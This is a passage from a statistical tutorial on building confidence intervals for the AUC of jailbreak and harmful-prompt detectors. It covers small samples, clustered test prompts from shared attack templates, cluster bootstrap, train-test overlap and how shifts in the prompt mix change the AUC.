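| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.99 |

For most detectors the bound is very cautious. If scores in both classes are normal with equal spread, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.99, rather than the bound's 0.94, to have a 5% chance of perfectly separating 50 prompts per class. But we cannot raise the bound without making assumptions about the scores. A detector that completely misses 5.8% of harmful prompts and catches the rest has an AUC of 0.942, and a sample of 50 harmful prompts has a 5% chance of containing none of the kind it misses. A single new attack family could produce this pattern.

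The same idea works when some pairs are in the wrong order, as long as we match the prompts before looking at the scores. The number of correctly ordered pairs is then an ordinary count of successes in k trials, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid. If 48 of 50 pairs are correct, the one-sided lower bound is 0.88. However, in a test set with 50 prompts per class, this method uses only 50 of the 2,500 possible pairs.

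Kolev and colleagues also report that the highest healthy score was 0.142 and the lowest patient score was 0.419. This gap is too wide for rounding to have created the separation, but it doesn't show that the two groups were hard to tell apart. The same selection procedure had an AUC of only 0.730 when the negatives were intensive-care patients without an infection. A jailbreak detector tested against tidy benign instructions may also have a lower AUC on harder negatives.

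### An interval from the error rate

Cortes and Mohri (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, proposed another interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. It uses only the two class sizes and the number of items the classifier gets wrong at its threshold. They assume that all rankings with that number of errors are equally likely, and calculate the mean and variance of the AUC over them. They then use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, to calculate a range for the AUC, and widen that range to allow for uncertainty in the error rate.

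For 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts and an error rate of 10%, the simplest version of Cortes and Mohri's method gives a wide interval, from 0.83 to 0.96. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.88 to 0.92 for an estimated AUC of 0.90. Part of the difference comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with about 6.3. Cortes and Mohri use a tighter version of the method in their experiments. On four of six public datasets, its standard deviation was smaller than the one estimated from the ranked data, for example 0.030 against 0.044. They count this as an advantage, but they compared only standard deviations and did not measure coverage.

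Their central assumption, that all rankings with a given number of errors are equally likely, is also stronger than it looks. It implies that the classifier orders the flagged prompts at random, and likewise the unflagged ones. With equal class sizes, the expected AUC is then one minus the error rate. Real detectors rank prompts well on both sides of the threshold, and safety teams often choose a strict threshold that produces far more missed attacks than false alarms.

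A detector with an AUC of 0.98, whose scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, catches about 72% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flags 1% of benign ones. On 500 prompts of each class, it raises 5 false alarms and misses 140 attacks, an error rate of 14.5%. The simplest version of the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.93, well below the true AUC. The disjoint-pairs method also gives a wide interval, but that interval does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

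### The case against normal approximations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using intervals based on the central limit theorem when a language model benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. They deliberately give no exact cut-off, because it would depend on the evaluation.

Their main evidence concerns accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on shorter benchmarks. The percentile bootstrap interval also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior both stayed close to 95%. The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy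 instead of from the observed accuracy. If a model answers all 20 questions on a benchmark correctly, the usual interval is 1 to 1, while both alternatives have a lower limit of about 0.84.

The comparison favours the Bayesian interval because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Under that condition, a credible interval is guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of accuracy and found that the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally at least as high as the normal approximation's.

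The warning about accuracy also applies to AUC, because the plain DeLong interval has the same faults: limits above 1, zero width at a perfect score and low coverage near it. For the detector that misses 10% of harmful prompts completely, the AUC is the share of harmful prompts it catches, so the accuracy results apply directly with N = 20. The number to compare with "a few hundred" is therefore the number of harmful prompts. A test set of 519 prompts can behave like a benchmark with 19 questions if only 19 of the prompts are harmful.

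The remedies apply less well to AUC. The Wilson interval needs independent trials, and an AUC has no natural number of them. Bowyer and colleagues also study the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly positive with the share of positives that the classifier finds. F1 is not a simple average either, and they handle it by putting a flat prior on the four possible outcomes, such as a false positive. This effectively adds one imaginary item of each kind, so the interval never shrinks to a single point. An AUC depends on the full order of the scores, which does not reduce to four categories. The closest equivalent is the Bayesian bootstrap, but it adds no imaginary prompts, so it gives an interval from 1 to 1 under perfect separation. The logit interval and the disjoint-pairs bound can be used for AUC instead.

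### Uncertainty from the training data

So far, every coverage figure has treated the classifier as fixed. Coverage can be much lower when we want to judge the training method. In the logistic regressions of Kampf and colleagues, DeLong's interval covered the fitted model's AUC about 95% of the time but the AUC of the true weights only 68% of the time. The table shows the full set of runs and when the problem appears. The gap is the average amount by which the estimated AUC fell below 0.74, the AUC of the true weights.

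| Features | Training items | Test items | Gap | Standard deviation of the estimate | Coverage, fitted model | Coverage, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 800 | 200 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 800 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 94.6% | 68.4% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 95.2% | 90.4% |

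The gap depends mainly on the number of features per training item. It is about 0.05 with one feature for every eight training items, and below 0.01 with ten times as much data. The small test set in the first row makes the interval wide enough to hide the gap, but the interval in the fourth row is too narrow to do so. Kampf and colleagues prove that the problem disappears in the limit, because the true weights give the highest possible AUC and small errors in the weights near that maximum barely lower the AUC.

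Simplifying the model may or may not improve coverage, depending on how many features carry the signal. Repeat runs used the LASSO, a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. With 100 features and 800 training items, coverage of the true-weights AUC rose to 94.5% when a single feature carried all the signal, but fell to 0.7% when the signal was spread across the features.

For most purposes, the true weights are the wrong target. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) compares the final model's performance with the average performance over repeated training on new samples. In large samples, the error in estimating the final model's performance depends only on which items we use for evaluation, because the estimate and its target involve the same fitted model. The error in estimating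 the average also depends on which items we used for training. This extra variation is small in the fourth row of the table, where the estimates from repeated training and testing had a standard deviation of 0.0385, against a typical DeLong standard error of 0.0376. A normal approximation therefore suggests that the interval would have covered the average AUC of 0.682 about 94% of the time. Coverage in that row is low because the target was 0.74. Neural networks can vary more between training runs, and then an interval from a single run is too short for the average.

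Takano and colleagues study the harder case in which no separate test set exists, so the same items serve for training and testing. The measured AUC is then too high, and statisticians call the excess optimism. Their optimism error bootstrap makes an interval for the final model as follows:

1. Train the classifier on all the items and compute its AUC on those items, A.
2. Draw a bootstrap resample and train a new classifier on it. Compute the new classifier's AUC on the resample, A*, and on the original items, A°.
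3. Record A − (A* − A°), which subtracts this resample's estimate of the optimism.
4. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

A slower version re-estimates the optimism within each resample by resampling again. In simulations, its coverage for the final model's AUC was generally closer to 95% than that of two older bootstrap methods, whose intervals reflect how the AUC varies across repeated training. The quick version gave similar results to the slow one when the data had many positive cases per feature, but its intervals could be too narrow when there were few. A linear probe can have thousands of inputs and only a few hundred harmful training prompts, so using a held-out test set is much safer.

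### Choosing a method

For independent prompts and a fixed classifier, the simulations support the following choices. "Smaller class" means the number of harmful or benign prompts, whichever is lower.

| Situation | Interval to use |
|---|---|
| Perfect separation, any size | One-sided disjoint-pairs bound |
| Fewer than about 20 in the smaller class | Logit interval with the permutation multiplier |
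| 20 to 100 in the smaller class | Logit interval with DeLong's standard error, or empirical likelihood |
| More than 100 in the smaller class, AUC below 0.9 | DeLong, logit or bootstrap, which differ little |
| More than 100 in the smaller class, AUC above 0.9 | Logit interval |
| Only a published AUC and class sizes, ratio of at most one to two | Modified Wald interval |

With fewer than 20 harmful prompts, no method gives an interval that is both short and reliable. If the scores are close to normal after a transformation, Cortese and Ventura's corrected likelihood interval is an alternative, since it covered the true AUC 95% of the time with five items per class.

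Evidence on coverage is scarcest at the high AUCs where many safety classifiers now operate. Kottas and colleagues studied AUCs only up to 0.91, Kampf and colleagues up to 0.92 and Pauly and colleagues up to 0.8, while many jailbreak detectors have reported AUCs above 0.98. Hanley and McNeil's rule, which requires the equivalent of at least five independent pairs in the wrong order, gives a rough idea of how much data such detectors need. Under their exponential formula, a symmetric interval requires 29 prompts per class at an AUC of 0.90, 55 at 0.95 and 255 at 0.99. Even this rule is lenient. With 100 items per class and an AUC of 0.92, there are about 14 such pairs by this measure, yet DeLong's interval covered the true AUC only 93.7% of the time. Before relying on an interval for a detector with such a high AUC, evaluators can run their own simulation with score distributions that resemble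 the detector's, including a small share of harmful prompts that it misses completely.

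## Test prompts that are not independent

The methods so far assume that prompts are independent, but in safety test sets they rarely are. People build these sets by filling one attack template with many requests, paraphrasing one request many times, or sampling several responses to one prompt. Logs of real traffic contain successive turns of one conversation, many conversations from one user, and runs of similar prompts in the same week. Items that share an origin form a cluster. A detector tends to rank the items in a cluster well or badly together, so each additional item adds less information than the first.

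The number of clusters can be far below the number of rows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer generated from it as one cluster, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters. For one of its measurements, treating the rows as independent would overstate the sample size more than a hundredfold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a test from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. In one of those four cases, the safeguards failed in about half of the responses. The 1,640 responses therefore cannot be counted as independent tests.

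Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case in a released jailbreak collection, where all 500 prompts from the SAA attack contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. These prompts therefore contain no information about how the AUC varies between requests. For the detector MTK on the language model Llama-3, the AUC on them was 0.918, and the Hanley–McNeil formula would put an interval from about 0.90 to 0.94 around it. On the 850 SAA prompts with different requests, described earlier, the AUC was 0.851. It also fell on Vicuna, from 0.850 to 0.745, but hardly changed on two other models. Part of the drop may come from attaching strings to requests they were not optimised for.

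### Within-cluster correlation and the design effect

The within-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike two items from the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 if they are interchangeable. We can estimate it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

Suppose each cluster has c items. Each item then has a covariance of ρσ² with the c − 1 others in its cluster, where σ² is the variance of a single item. Adding these covariances multiplies the variance of an average by

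design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 500 prompts, 50 from each of 10 templates, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5 and the effective sample size is about 20. Writing more prompts for the same templates would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, here 20.

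For an AUC, the relevant correlation is between placement values. If the 500 harmful prompts come from 10 templates and the 500 benign prompts are independent, only the harmful part of the variance, σ_H²/m, is multiplied by the design effect. At an AUC of 0.949, the Hanley–McNeil standard error rises from 0.007 to 0.035, the same as for an attack family with 19 independent prompts.

When clusters differ in size, c should be the average size of a randomly chosen item's cluster, which gives large clusters more weight. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, with an ordinary mean cluster size of 50 and a weighted mean of 61. For setting a threshold on these data, the design effect gave an estimated effective sample size of 812, while the spread across repeated resamples implied about 1,300. The design effect is a rough guide to precision, but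 both figures are much closer to 500 than to 25,028.

Some attacks overlap without forming clean clusters. For these, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the similarity of two jailbreaks by the share of their building blocks that they have in common, ignoring blocks that every jailbreak contains. If R is the table of similarities and w the list of weights, then

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / (wᵀRw).

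With equal weights, the effective number of attacks is the squared number of attacks divided by the sum of all entries in R. For example, if two of three attacks have a similarity of 0.5 and the third has no similarity to either, the three count as 9/4 = 2.25 attacks. If R contains ρ within clusters and 0 between them, the formula gives the same answer as the design effect. However, a detector may give quite different scores to two attacks built from the same parts, so it is better to estimate R from the scores when there are enough of them.

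### Obuchowski's variance

Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clustered data in 1997, without requiring a value for ρ. According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), she showed that tests find spurious differences too often when they ignore the correlation within patients. Cleveland Clinic's *FORTRAN PROGRAM TO ESTIMATE THE AREA UNDER THE ROC CURVE* implements her calculation:

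1. Compute the placement value of every item against all items of the other class, including those in its own cluster.
2. Subtract the AUC from each placement value.
3. In each cluster i, add up these deviations for the harmful items to get Hᵢ, and for the benign items to get Bᵢ.
4. Combine the sums:

Var(Â) = [K_H/(K_H − 1)] ΣHᵢ²/m² + [K_B/(K_B − 1)] ΣBᵢ²/n² + [2K/(K − 1)] ΣHᵢBᵢ/(mn).

K is the number of clusters, K_H the number with at least one harmful item, and K_B the number with at least one benign item. If every item is its own cluster, the first two terms are DeLong's variance and the third is zero. Adding the deviations within each cluster before squaring them captures the dependence, because errors that occur together no longer average out. The third term is a covariance, and only clusters that contain both classes contribute to it.

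In the nine-prompt test set, suppose the harmful prompts scored 0.9 and 0.8 share a template, and the benign prompts scored 0.6 and 0.5 are paraphrases of one question. The cluster sums are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for the harmful prompts, and −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the benign prompts. The first two terms of the variance are 0.0131 and 0.0064, so the standard error is 0.140, compared with 0.117 without clusters.

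Suppose instead that all four prompts belong to one cluster because they concern explosives. The first two terms stay the same, but the third is −0.0072 and the standard error falls to 0.111. A topic that raises the scores of all its prompts improves the ranking of the harmful ones and worsens that of the benign ones, so the two effects partly cancel.

Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces Obuchowski's example, in which two readers rated scans of 65 arteries from 36 patients. Fourteen patients had both a diseased and a healthy artery. The first reader's AUC was 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011, and the plain interval ran from 0.963 to 1.005. Adjusting for clustering can still leave a limit above 1, but the logit transformation again fixes this and gives 0.941 to 0.996. Applying the same sums to the differences between the two readers' placement values gives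 a standard error of 0.007 for the difference between their AUCs.

In *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, Michael and Tian derive the same variance differently and distinguish two AUCs. The population AUC compares a harmful and a benign item from anywhere in the data. The personalized AUC compares items within one cluster and averages over clusters. If scores are normal with equal spread, cluster sizes are unrelated to scores, and every pair of scores in a cluster has correlation ρ, a population AUC of 0.80 with ρ = 0.5 corresponds to a personalized AUC of 0.88. The personalized AUC can also be the lower of the two. For example, if most prompts about explosives are harmful and most about cooking are benign, a detector that recognises only topics may have a high population AUC but rank harmful and benign questions about explosives at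 random. Obuchowski's interval is for the population AUC, so it does not show how well a detector ranks items within a cluster.

### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap imitates drawing new templates or new users instead of new prompts:

1. Draw as many clusters as the test set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Include every item of each drawn cluster, twice if the cluster was drawn twice.
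3. Compute the AUC, then repeat and take percentiles as in the ordinary bootstrap.

If each cluster contains only one class, we can draw harmful and benign clusters separately. If we drew them together from a test set with 10 attack templates and 500 independent benign prompts, some resamples would contain 4 templates and others 16.

After drawing a cluster of c items, the hierarchical bootstrap also draws c items from that cluster with replacement. Pang and colleagues, who tested both methods, suggest extending this resampling to more levels, such as trials, animals within trials and measurements within animals.

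The extra step usually makes the interval too wide. The average of a drawn cluster already includes the chance variation of its items, and drawing the items again adds most of that variation a second time. With six independent items per cluster, this should multiply the width by √(1 + 5/6) = 1.35. In the simulations by Pang and colleagues with almost no within-cluster correlation, the hierarchical intervals were 1.34 to 1.35 times as wide as the cluster bootstrap intervals and covered the true AUC about 99% of the time.

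When clusters are nested, such as turns within conversations within users, the cluster bootstrap should resample at the highest level that could cause dependence. Resampling conversations treats two conversations from the same user as independent.

### When ignoring clusters does the most harm

Pang and colleagues took their simulation parameters from a blood test for a pig virus. Each simulated dataset had 100 animals, with six measurements per animal. In the first study, 40 animals had only negative samples, and the other 60 had one negative sample followed by five positive ones. In the second study, all six samples from an animal belonged to the same class. When within-animal correlation was moderate or strong, the ordinary bootstrap's confidence intervals contained the true AUC in only 55% to 82% of runs, while the cluster bootstrap had about 94% coverage throughout.

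*Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this. The paper simulated 20 to 100 families, with two or three people per family and two measurements per person, and correlations of 0.5 within families and 0.8 within people. DeLong's interval, which ignores these correlations, still had an average coverage of 93.8% in the main simulations, about one point below the 95% target. Ignoring clusters does not explain this shortfall, because Obuchowski's method, which accounts for them, had a slightly lower average of 93.5%. The paper's own method, which models the scores as normal and computes the interval on a transformed scale, averaged 95.1%.

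The likely explanation is that Bay and colleagues assigned each measurement to a class by a separate random draw, so most families contained both classes. An influence shared within a family then partly cancels, as in the explosives example.

We can test this explanation with a rough calculation. Suppose that a cluster's shared influence moves all its scores equally, and that placement values respond equally in both classes but in opposite directions. If cluster i contains mᵢ of the m harmful items and nᵢ of the n benign ones, the design effect becomes

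1 − ρ + ρ Σ(mᵢ/m − nᵢ/n)² / (1/m + 1/n).

When all c items in a cluster belong to the same class, this factor is the usual 1 + (c − 1)ρ. If a separate random draw decides each item's class, the factor averages about 1, so clustering does not reduce precision. If every cluster has the same mix of classes, it is 1 − ρ, and the clustered test set gives a more precise estimate than a test set of independent items. For the two studies by Pang and colleagues, it is 1 + 3ρ and 1 + 5ρ. The table compares the coverage expected from an interval that leaves out this factor with the coverage they observed for the ordinary bootstrap.

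| Classes within animals | ρ | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 animals mixed | 0.45 | 80% | 81–82% |
| 60 of 100 animals mixed | 0.98 | 68% | 63–65% |
| no animals mixed | 0.45 | 72% | 74–75% |
| no animals mixed | 0.98 | 58% | 55–57% |

The agreement supports the explanation. Bay and colleagues' real datasets also fit it, since a person's blood pressure status tends to persist and to run in families. In 3,143 visits by 966 people from 319 families, the AUC for predicting high blood pressure was 0.76, with a DeLong interval of 0.74–0.77. Allowing for repeated visits widened the interval to 0.73–0.78, and allowing for families as well widened it to 0.72–0.79, more than twice the original width. For an eye disease, the corresponding intervals around an AUC of 0.88 were 0.85–0.90, 0.85–0.91 and 0.82–0.92. However, the pig data from which Pang and colleagues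 took their parameters do not fit the explanation, because the cluster bootstrap interval was slightly narrower than the ordinary one.

Attack templates are the worst case, because test set makers normally fill them only with harmful requests. Putting benign requests into the same templates would cancel much of the templates' shared effect on scores and show whether the detector reacts to the request or only to the template. But it would also change the benign population, so the resulting AUC would measure something different from an AUC computed against ordinary traffic.

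### Few clusters

Obuchowski's variance and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the variation between clusters from those in the test set, and there are often only a handful. Michael and Tian simulated 60 clusters and found that a joint 95% region for two AUCs covered the true values 90% to 95% of the time, with lower coverage at higher AUCs. With 10 clusters, the cluster bootstrap understates the variance between clusters by about a tenth, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap understates variance in small classes. For a formula-based interval with 10 clusters, a sensible minimum correction is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom.

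In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how badly having few clusters can affect an evaluation, though for accuracy rather than AUC. The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and compared accuracy on each draw with accuracy on the whole pool.

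| Templates × problems | Standard deviation, percentage points | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap had 53% coverage, and with 40 tasks from one repository it had 0%, because every resample was the same.

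Qiu estimates ρ from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (c − 1)ρ). For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, and the correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. For SWE-bench, the results of 10 earlier systems served as the pilot, and coverage was 94% to 95% even with a single repository. The correction did not work well when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. Neither that score nor an AUC is a simple average of independent results, so Qiu's figures do not apply directly to an AUC. For an AUC, we would estimate ρ from placement values and enlarge only the variance of the clustered class. Since ρ also varied widely between the systems on SWE-bench, a value from one detector is only a starting point for another.

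Bowyer and colleagues tried a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution. Of the methods they tested, only this one had the right coverage on small benchmarks. A normal interval with clustered standard errors still covered the true accuracy too rarely. However, as in their simpler simulations, they generated the data from the Bayesian method's own model and priors. The natural counterpart for AUC would be a binormal model with a random shift for each cluster.

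A simpler approach is to use one item per cluster. Miao's *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* draws one observation at random from each cluster and applies the ordinary ROC methods. Repeating the draw and averaging the AUCs makes use of the remaining items. Every cluster then has equal weight, so a template with 10 prompts counts as much as one with 400, and the AUC can differ from the usual one. Using one item per cluster also keeps the disjoint-pairs bound valid when a detector separates the classes perfectly. For 500 prompts split equally among 10 templates, and at least 10 independent benign prompts, the lower bound is 0.74, the same as for 10 prompts, rather than 0.99.

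### Planning by number of sources

Qiu also asked whether pilot data can predict the precision of an evaluation before anyone runs it. On GSM-Symbolic, the simple design effect predicted that concentrating 100 problems on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77. The measured factor was 3.52. The gap arose because the 100-template design used a large share of all available templates, so its results varied unusually little. For t of T sources and c of the N problems in each, the variance is

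(1 − t/T)σ_b²/t + (1 − c/N)σ_w²/(tc),

where σ_b² is the variance between sources and σ_w² the variance within them. Qiu's full version also allows for difficulty levels and for randomness in the model's answers, and predicted a factor of 3.49. Single pilots were less accurate, with errors from −13% to +16%.

The corrections 1 − t/T and 1 − c/N are right for estimating the score on a fixed pool. They shrink the variance to zero once the evaluation includes everything in the pool. A safety evaluator who wants to estimate the score on templates that attackers have not yet written should omit these corrections.

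Without these corrections, we can use the design effect to calculate how many templates a jailbreak test needs. Suppose we expect an AUC of 0.949, have 500 independent benign prompts and harmful placement values with ρ = 0.5, and want the interval to extend 0.02 on either side of the estimate. Under the exponential assumption, we need about 237 effective harmful prompts.

| Prompts per template | Templates needed | Harmful prompts in total |
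|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 237 |
| 5 | 142 | 711 |
| 50 | 121 | 6,044 |

If new templates are easy to find, the most efficient design uses one prompt from each. Otherwise, it is worth including a few prompts per template, but almost never as many as fifty.

Qiu recommends fixing the mix of difficulty levels or subjects before estimating ρ, because differences between these groups can look like clustering. Likewise, in a jailbreak test set with a fixed number of prompts from each attack family, ρ should measure how similar prompts from the same template are beyond what their shared family explains.

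### The same requests under several attacks

Many benchmarks combine every request with every attack. A prompt then belongs to two clusters at once, and neither contains the other. Suppose 50 requests in 10 templates make 500 harmful prompts, and placement values have a correlation of 0.3 between prompts with the same template and 0.2 between prompts with the same request. The design effect is

1 + 49 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 17.5,

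so the effective sample size is about 29. An analysis that clustered only by request would use a design effect of 2.8 and claim an effective sample size of 179.

Obuchowski's variance can handle prompts clustered by both request and template. We compute it once with requests as clusters and once with templates, add the two, and subtract the variance computed with every prompt as its own cluster, because the sum counts that variance twice. With few requests or templates, the result can be erratic or even negative. Alternatively, a bootstrap can draw requests and templates separately, with replacement, and weight each prompt by the number of times its request was drawn multiplied by the number of times its template was drawn. This tends to give intervals that are somewhat too wide.

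Radiologists face the same structure when several of them read the same scans. As *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* explains, small lesions are hard for every reader, and experienced readers do better on every scan. The usual analysis is a model by Obuchowski and Rockette, which *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* describes. With attacks in place of readers and requests in place of scans, it splits the estimated AUC of detector i under attack j into

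Âᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall level, τᵢ the detector's own quality, Rⱼ the difficulty of the attack and (τR)ᵢⱼ the particular weakness of that detector against that attack. The errors εᵢⱼ are correlated because every AUC uses the same requests. If C is the covariance between a detector's errors under two attacks, its average AUC over J attacks has variance

(σ_R² + σ_τR² + σ_ε² − C)/J + C.

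Adding attacks shrinks the first term but not C. Reducing C requires more requests or more benign prompts. Using the first term also means treating the attacks as a random sample from a larger population, which is a strong assumption when attack families differ greatly.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats its first release partly as a study of such variance components, which come from the attacks, underlying requests, tested systems, automatic evaluators and human annotators. The smallest sample is the 24 underlying requests, and the developers plan to add more in the next release.

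### Data ordered in time

Prompts in the same week's traffic resemble each other, and they usually resemble the following week's prompts more than those from the same week a year later. The design effect, however, assumes that all items in a cluster are equally correlated. Bay and colleagues make the same assumption in their method and warn that it is often inappropriate for repeated measurements over time.

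If correlation fades as items get further apart in time, we can resample blocks of consecutive days. Each block must be long enough that items in different blocks are nearly independent, but short enough that the test period contains many blocks. Suppose the correlation between a detector's average placement values on two days is 0.5 for adjacent days and halves with each further day. The design effect for a long series is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3, so 182 days of traffic give about as much information as 61 independent days. Two-week blocks would be ample for this correlation, but 182 days contain only 13 of them, so we again have too few clusters. Shorter blocks would give us more clusters but split up more of the correlated days. Users who return week after week are crossed with the time blocks and make items in different blocks correlated, so resampling only by time may still make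 the interval too short.

Block resampling assumes that the data-generating process stays the same throughout. If the AUC has been falling because attackers have learned to avoid the detector, resampling blocks mixes early and late performance. Plotting each week's AUC with a clustered interval would show the decline better than any pooled interval.

### Choosing seeds and layers on the test set

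Choosing which result to report by test performance also biases the estimated AUC. Suppose someone tries 50 equally good random seeds, and chance differences between their estimated AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of the 50 will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so its estimated AUC will be about 0.011 too high. With 500 prompts per class and an AUC near 0.95, the usual interval extends 0.014 either side, so selection alone can shift the estimate by most of that distance. Tehabsim and colleagues leave open whether MTK's high-ranking released seeds were chosen by test performance. If they were, the same bias would affect their results.

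The same issue arises when choosing which of a language model's dozens of layers a linear probe should read. Tehabsim and colleagues chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the reference data, without using the test attacks. When folds are used this way, all prompts from a cluster should be in the same fold. If prompts from one template appear in several folds, cross-validation may select the layer whose activations best identify the template.

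When no separate data are available for choosing the seed or layer, the bootstrap can repeat the choice in each resample, just as the optimism corrections of Takano and colleagues repeat the training. A related problem affects comparisons between models. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, warn against DeLong's test when one model contains all the inputs of the other plus extra ones, and the same data are used to fit and compare them. If the extra inputs add nothing, the difference in AUC does not follow the normal distribution that the test assumes.

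### Duplicates across training and test sets

When test prompts also appear in the training set, the AUC partly reflects memorization. Suppose a fifth of the harmful test prompts are near-copies of training prompts and the detector ranks them all above every benign prompt, while its AUC on the rest is 0.90. The measured AUC will be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92. With about 500 prompts per class, this error of 0.02 is as large as the half-width of the confidence interval.

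Tehabsim and colleagues removed duplicates within their datasets, prompts shared between the threshold-setting and test sets, and any benign prompts from one collection that already appeared in MTK's reference bank. But exact matching does not find paraphrases or new requests in an old template. Qiu initially missed this kind of overlap by splitting templates into pilot and test sets separately within each difficulty level. No template appeared in both sets, but the three levels draw on the same original questions, and 28 to 37 of the pilot's roughly 35 questions also reached the test set through another level. Splitting by original question left the results for simple accuracy unchanged, but coverage for the 16-attempt score fell from 80% to 76% in the most concentrated design. This may be partly because the new pilot had fewer questions.

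For a jailbreak detector, the equivalent is to assign each underlying request and each template entirely to training or to testing before training begins. In a fully crossed benchmark, this means discarding the prompts that combine a training request with a test template or a test request with a training template. If the requests and the templates are each split evenly, this discards half of the prompts.

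## How the AUC changes with the mix of prompts

Even a large test set of independent prompts can give the wrong AUC for next month's traffic. It may contain the right kinds of attack and benign prompt in the wrong proportions, or lack some kinds. If only the proportions differ, we can calculate the AUC for the new mix from the scores we already have. If an attack family is missing, we have to predict its AUC from the other families, which is much less certain.

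### The mixture formula

Suppose a share pᵢ of harmful prompts comes from attack family i, and a share qⱼ of benign prompts comes from source j, such as coding questions or requests for fiction. If we draw one harmful and one benign prompt independently, they come from family i and source j with probability pᵢqⱼ. Let Aᵢⱼ be the AUC of family i against source j alone, which is the chance that such a pair is in the right order. Adding up over all combinations gives

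AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in medical data, gives a formula for the AUC across two groups of patients. Applied to prompts, the formula depends on the mix of prompts within each class but not on the ratio of harmful to benign prompts, so changing that ratio alone leaves the AUC unchanged.

Take a detector that faces two kinds of attack and two kinds of benign prompt:

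| | Easy benign prompts | Hard benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy attacks | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hard attacks | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If 80% of each class is easy, the AUC is

0.64 × 0.98 + 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.943.

If only 30% of attacks and 40% of benign prompts are easy, it is

0.12 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.70 = 0.826.

No prompt's score has changed, but pairs of a hard attack and a hard benign prompt now make up 42% of all pairs instead of 4%. With 500 prompts in each class, DeLong's interval around the first figure would run from about 0.930 to 0.957. (This and the following calculations assume normal scores with equal spread in all four groups, which reproduces the AUCs in the table almost exactly.)

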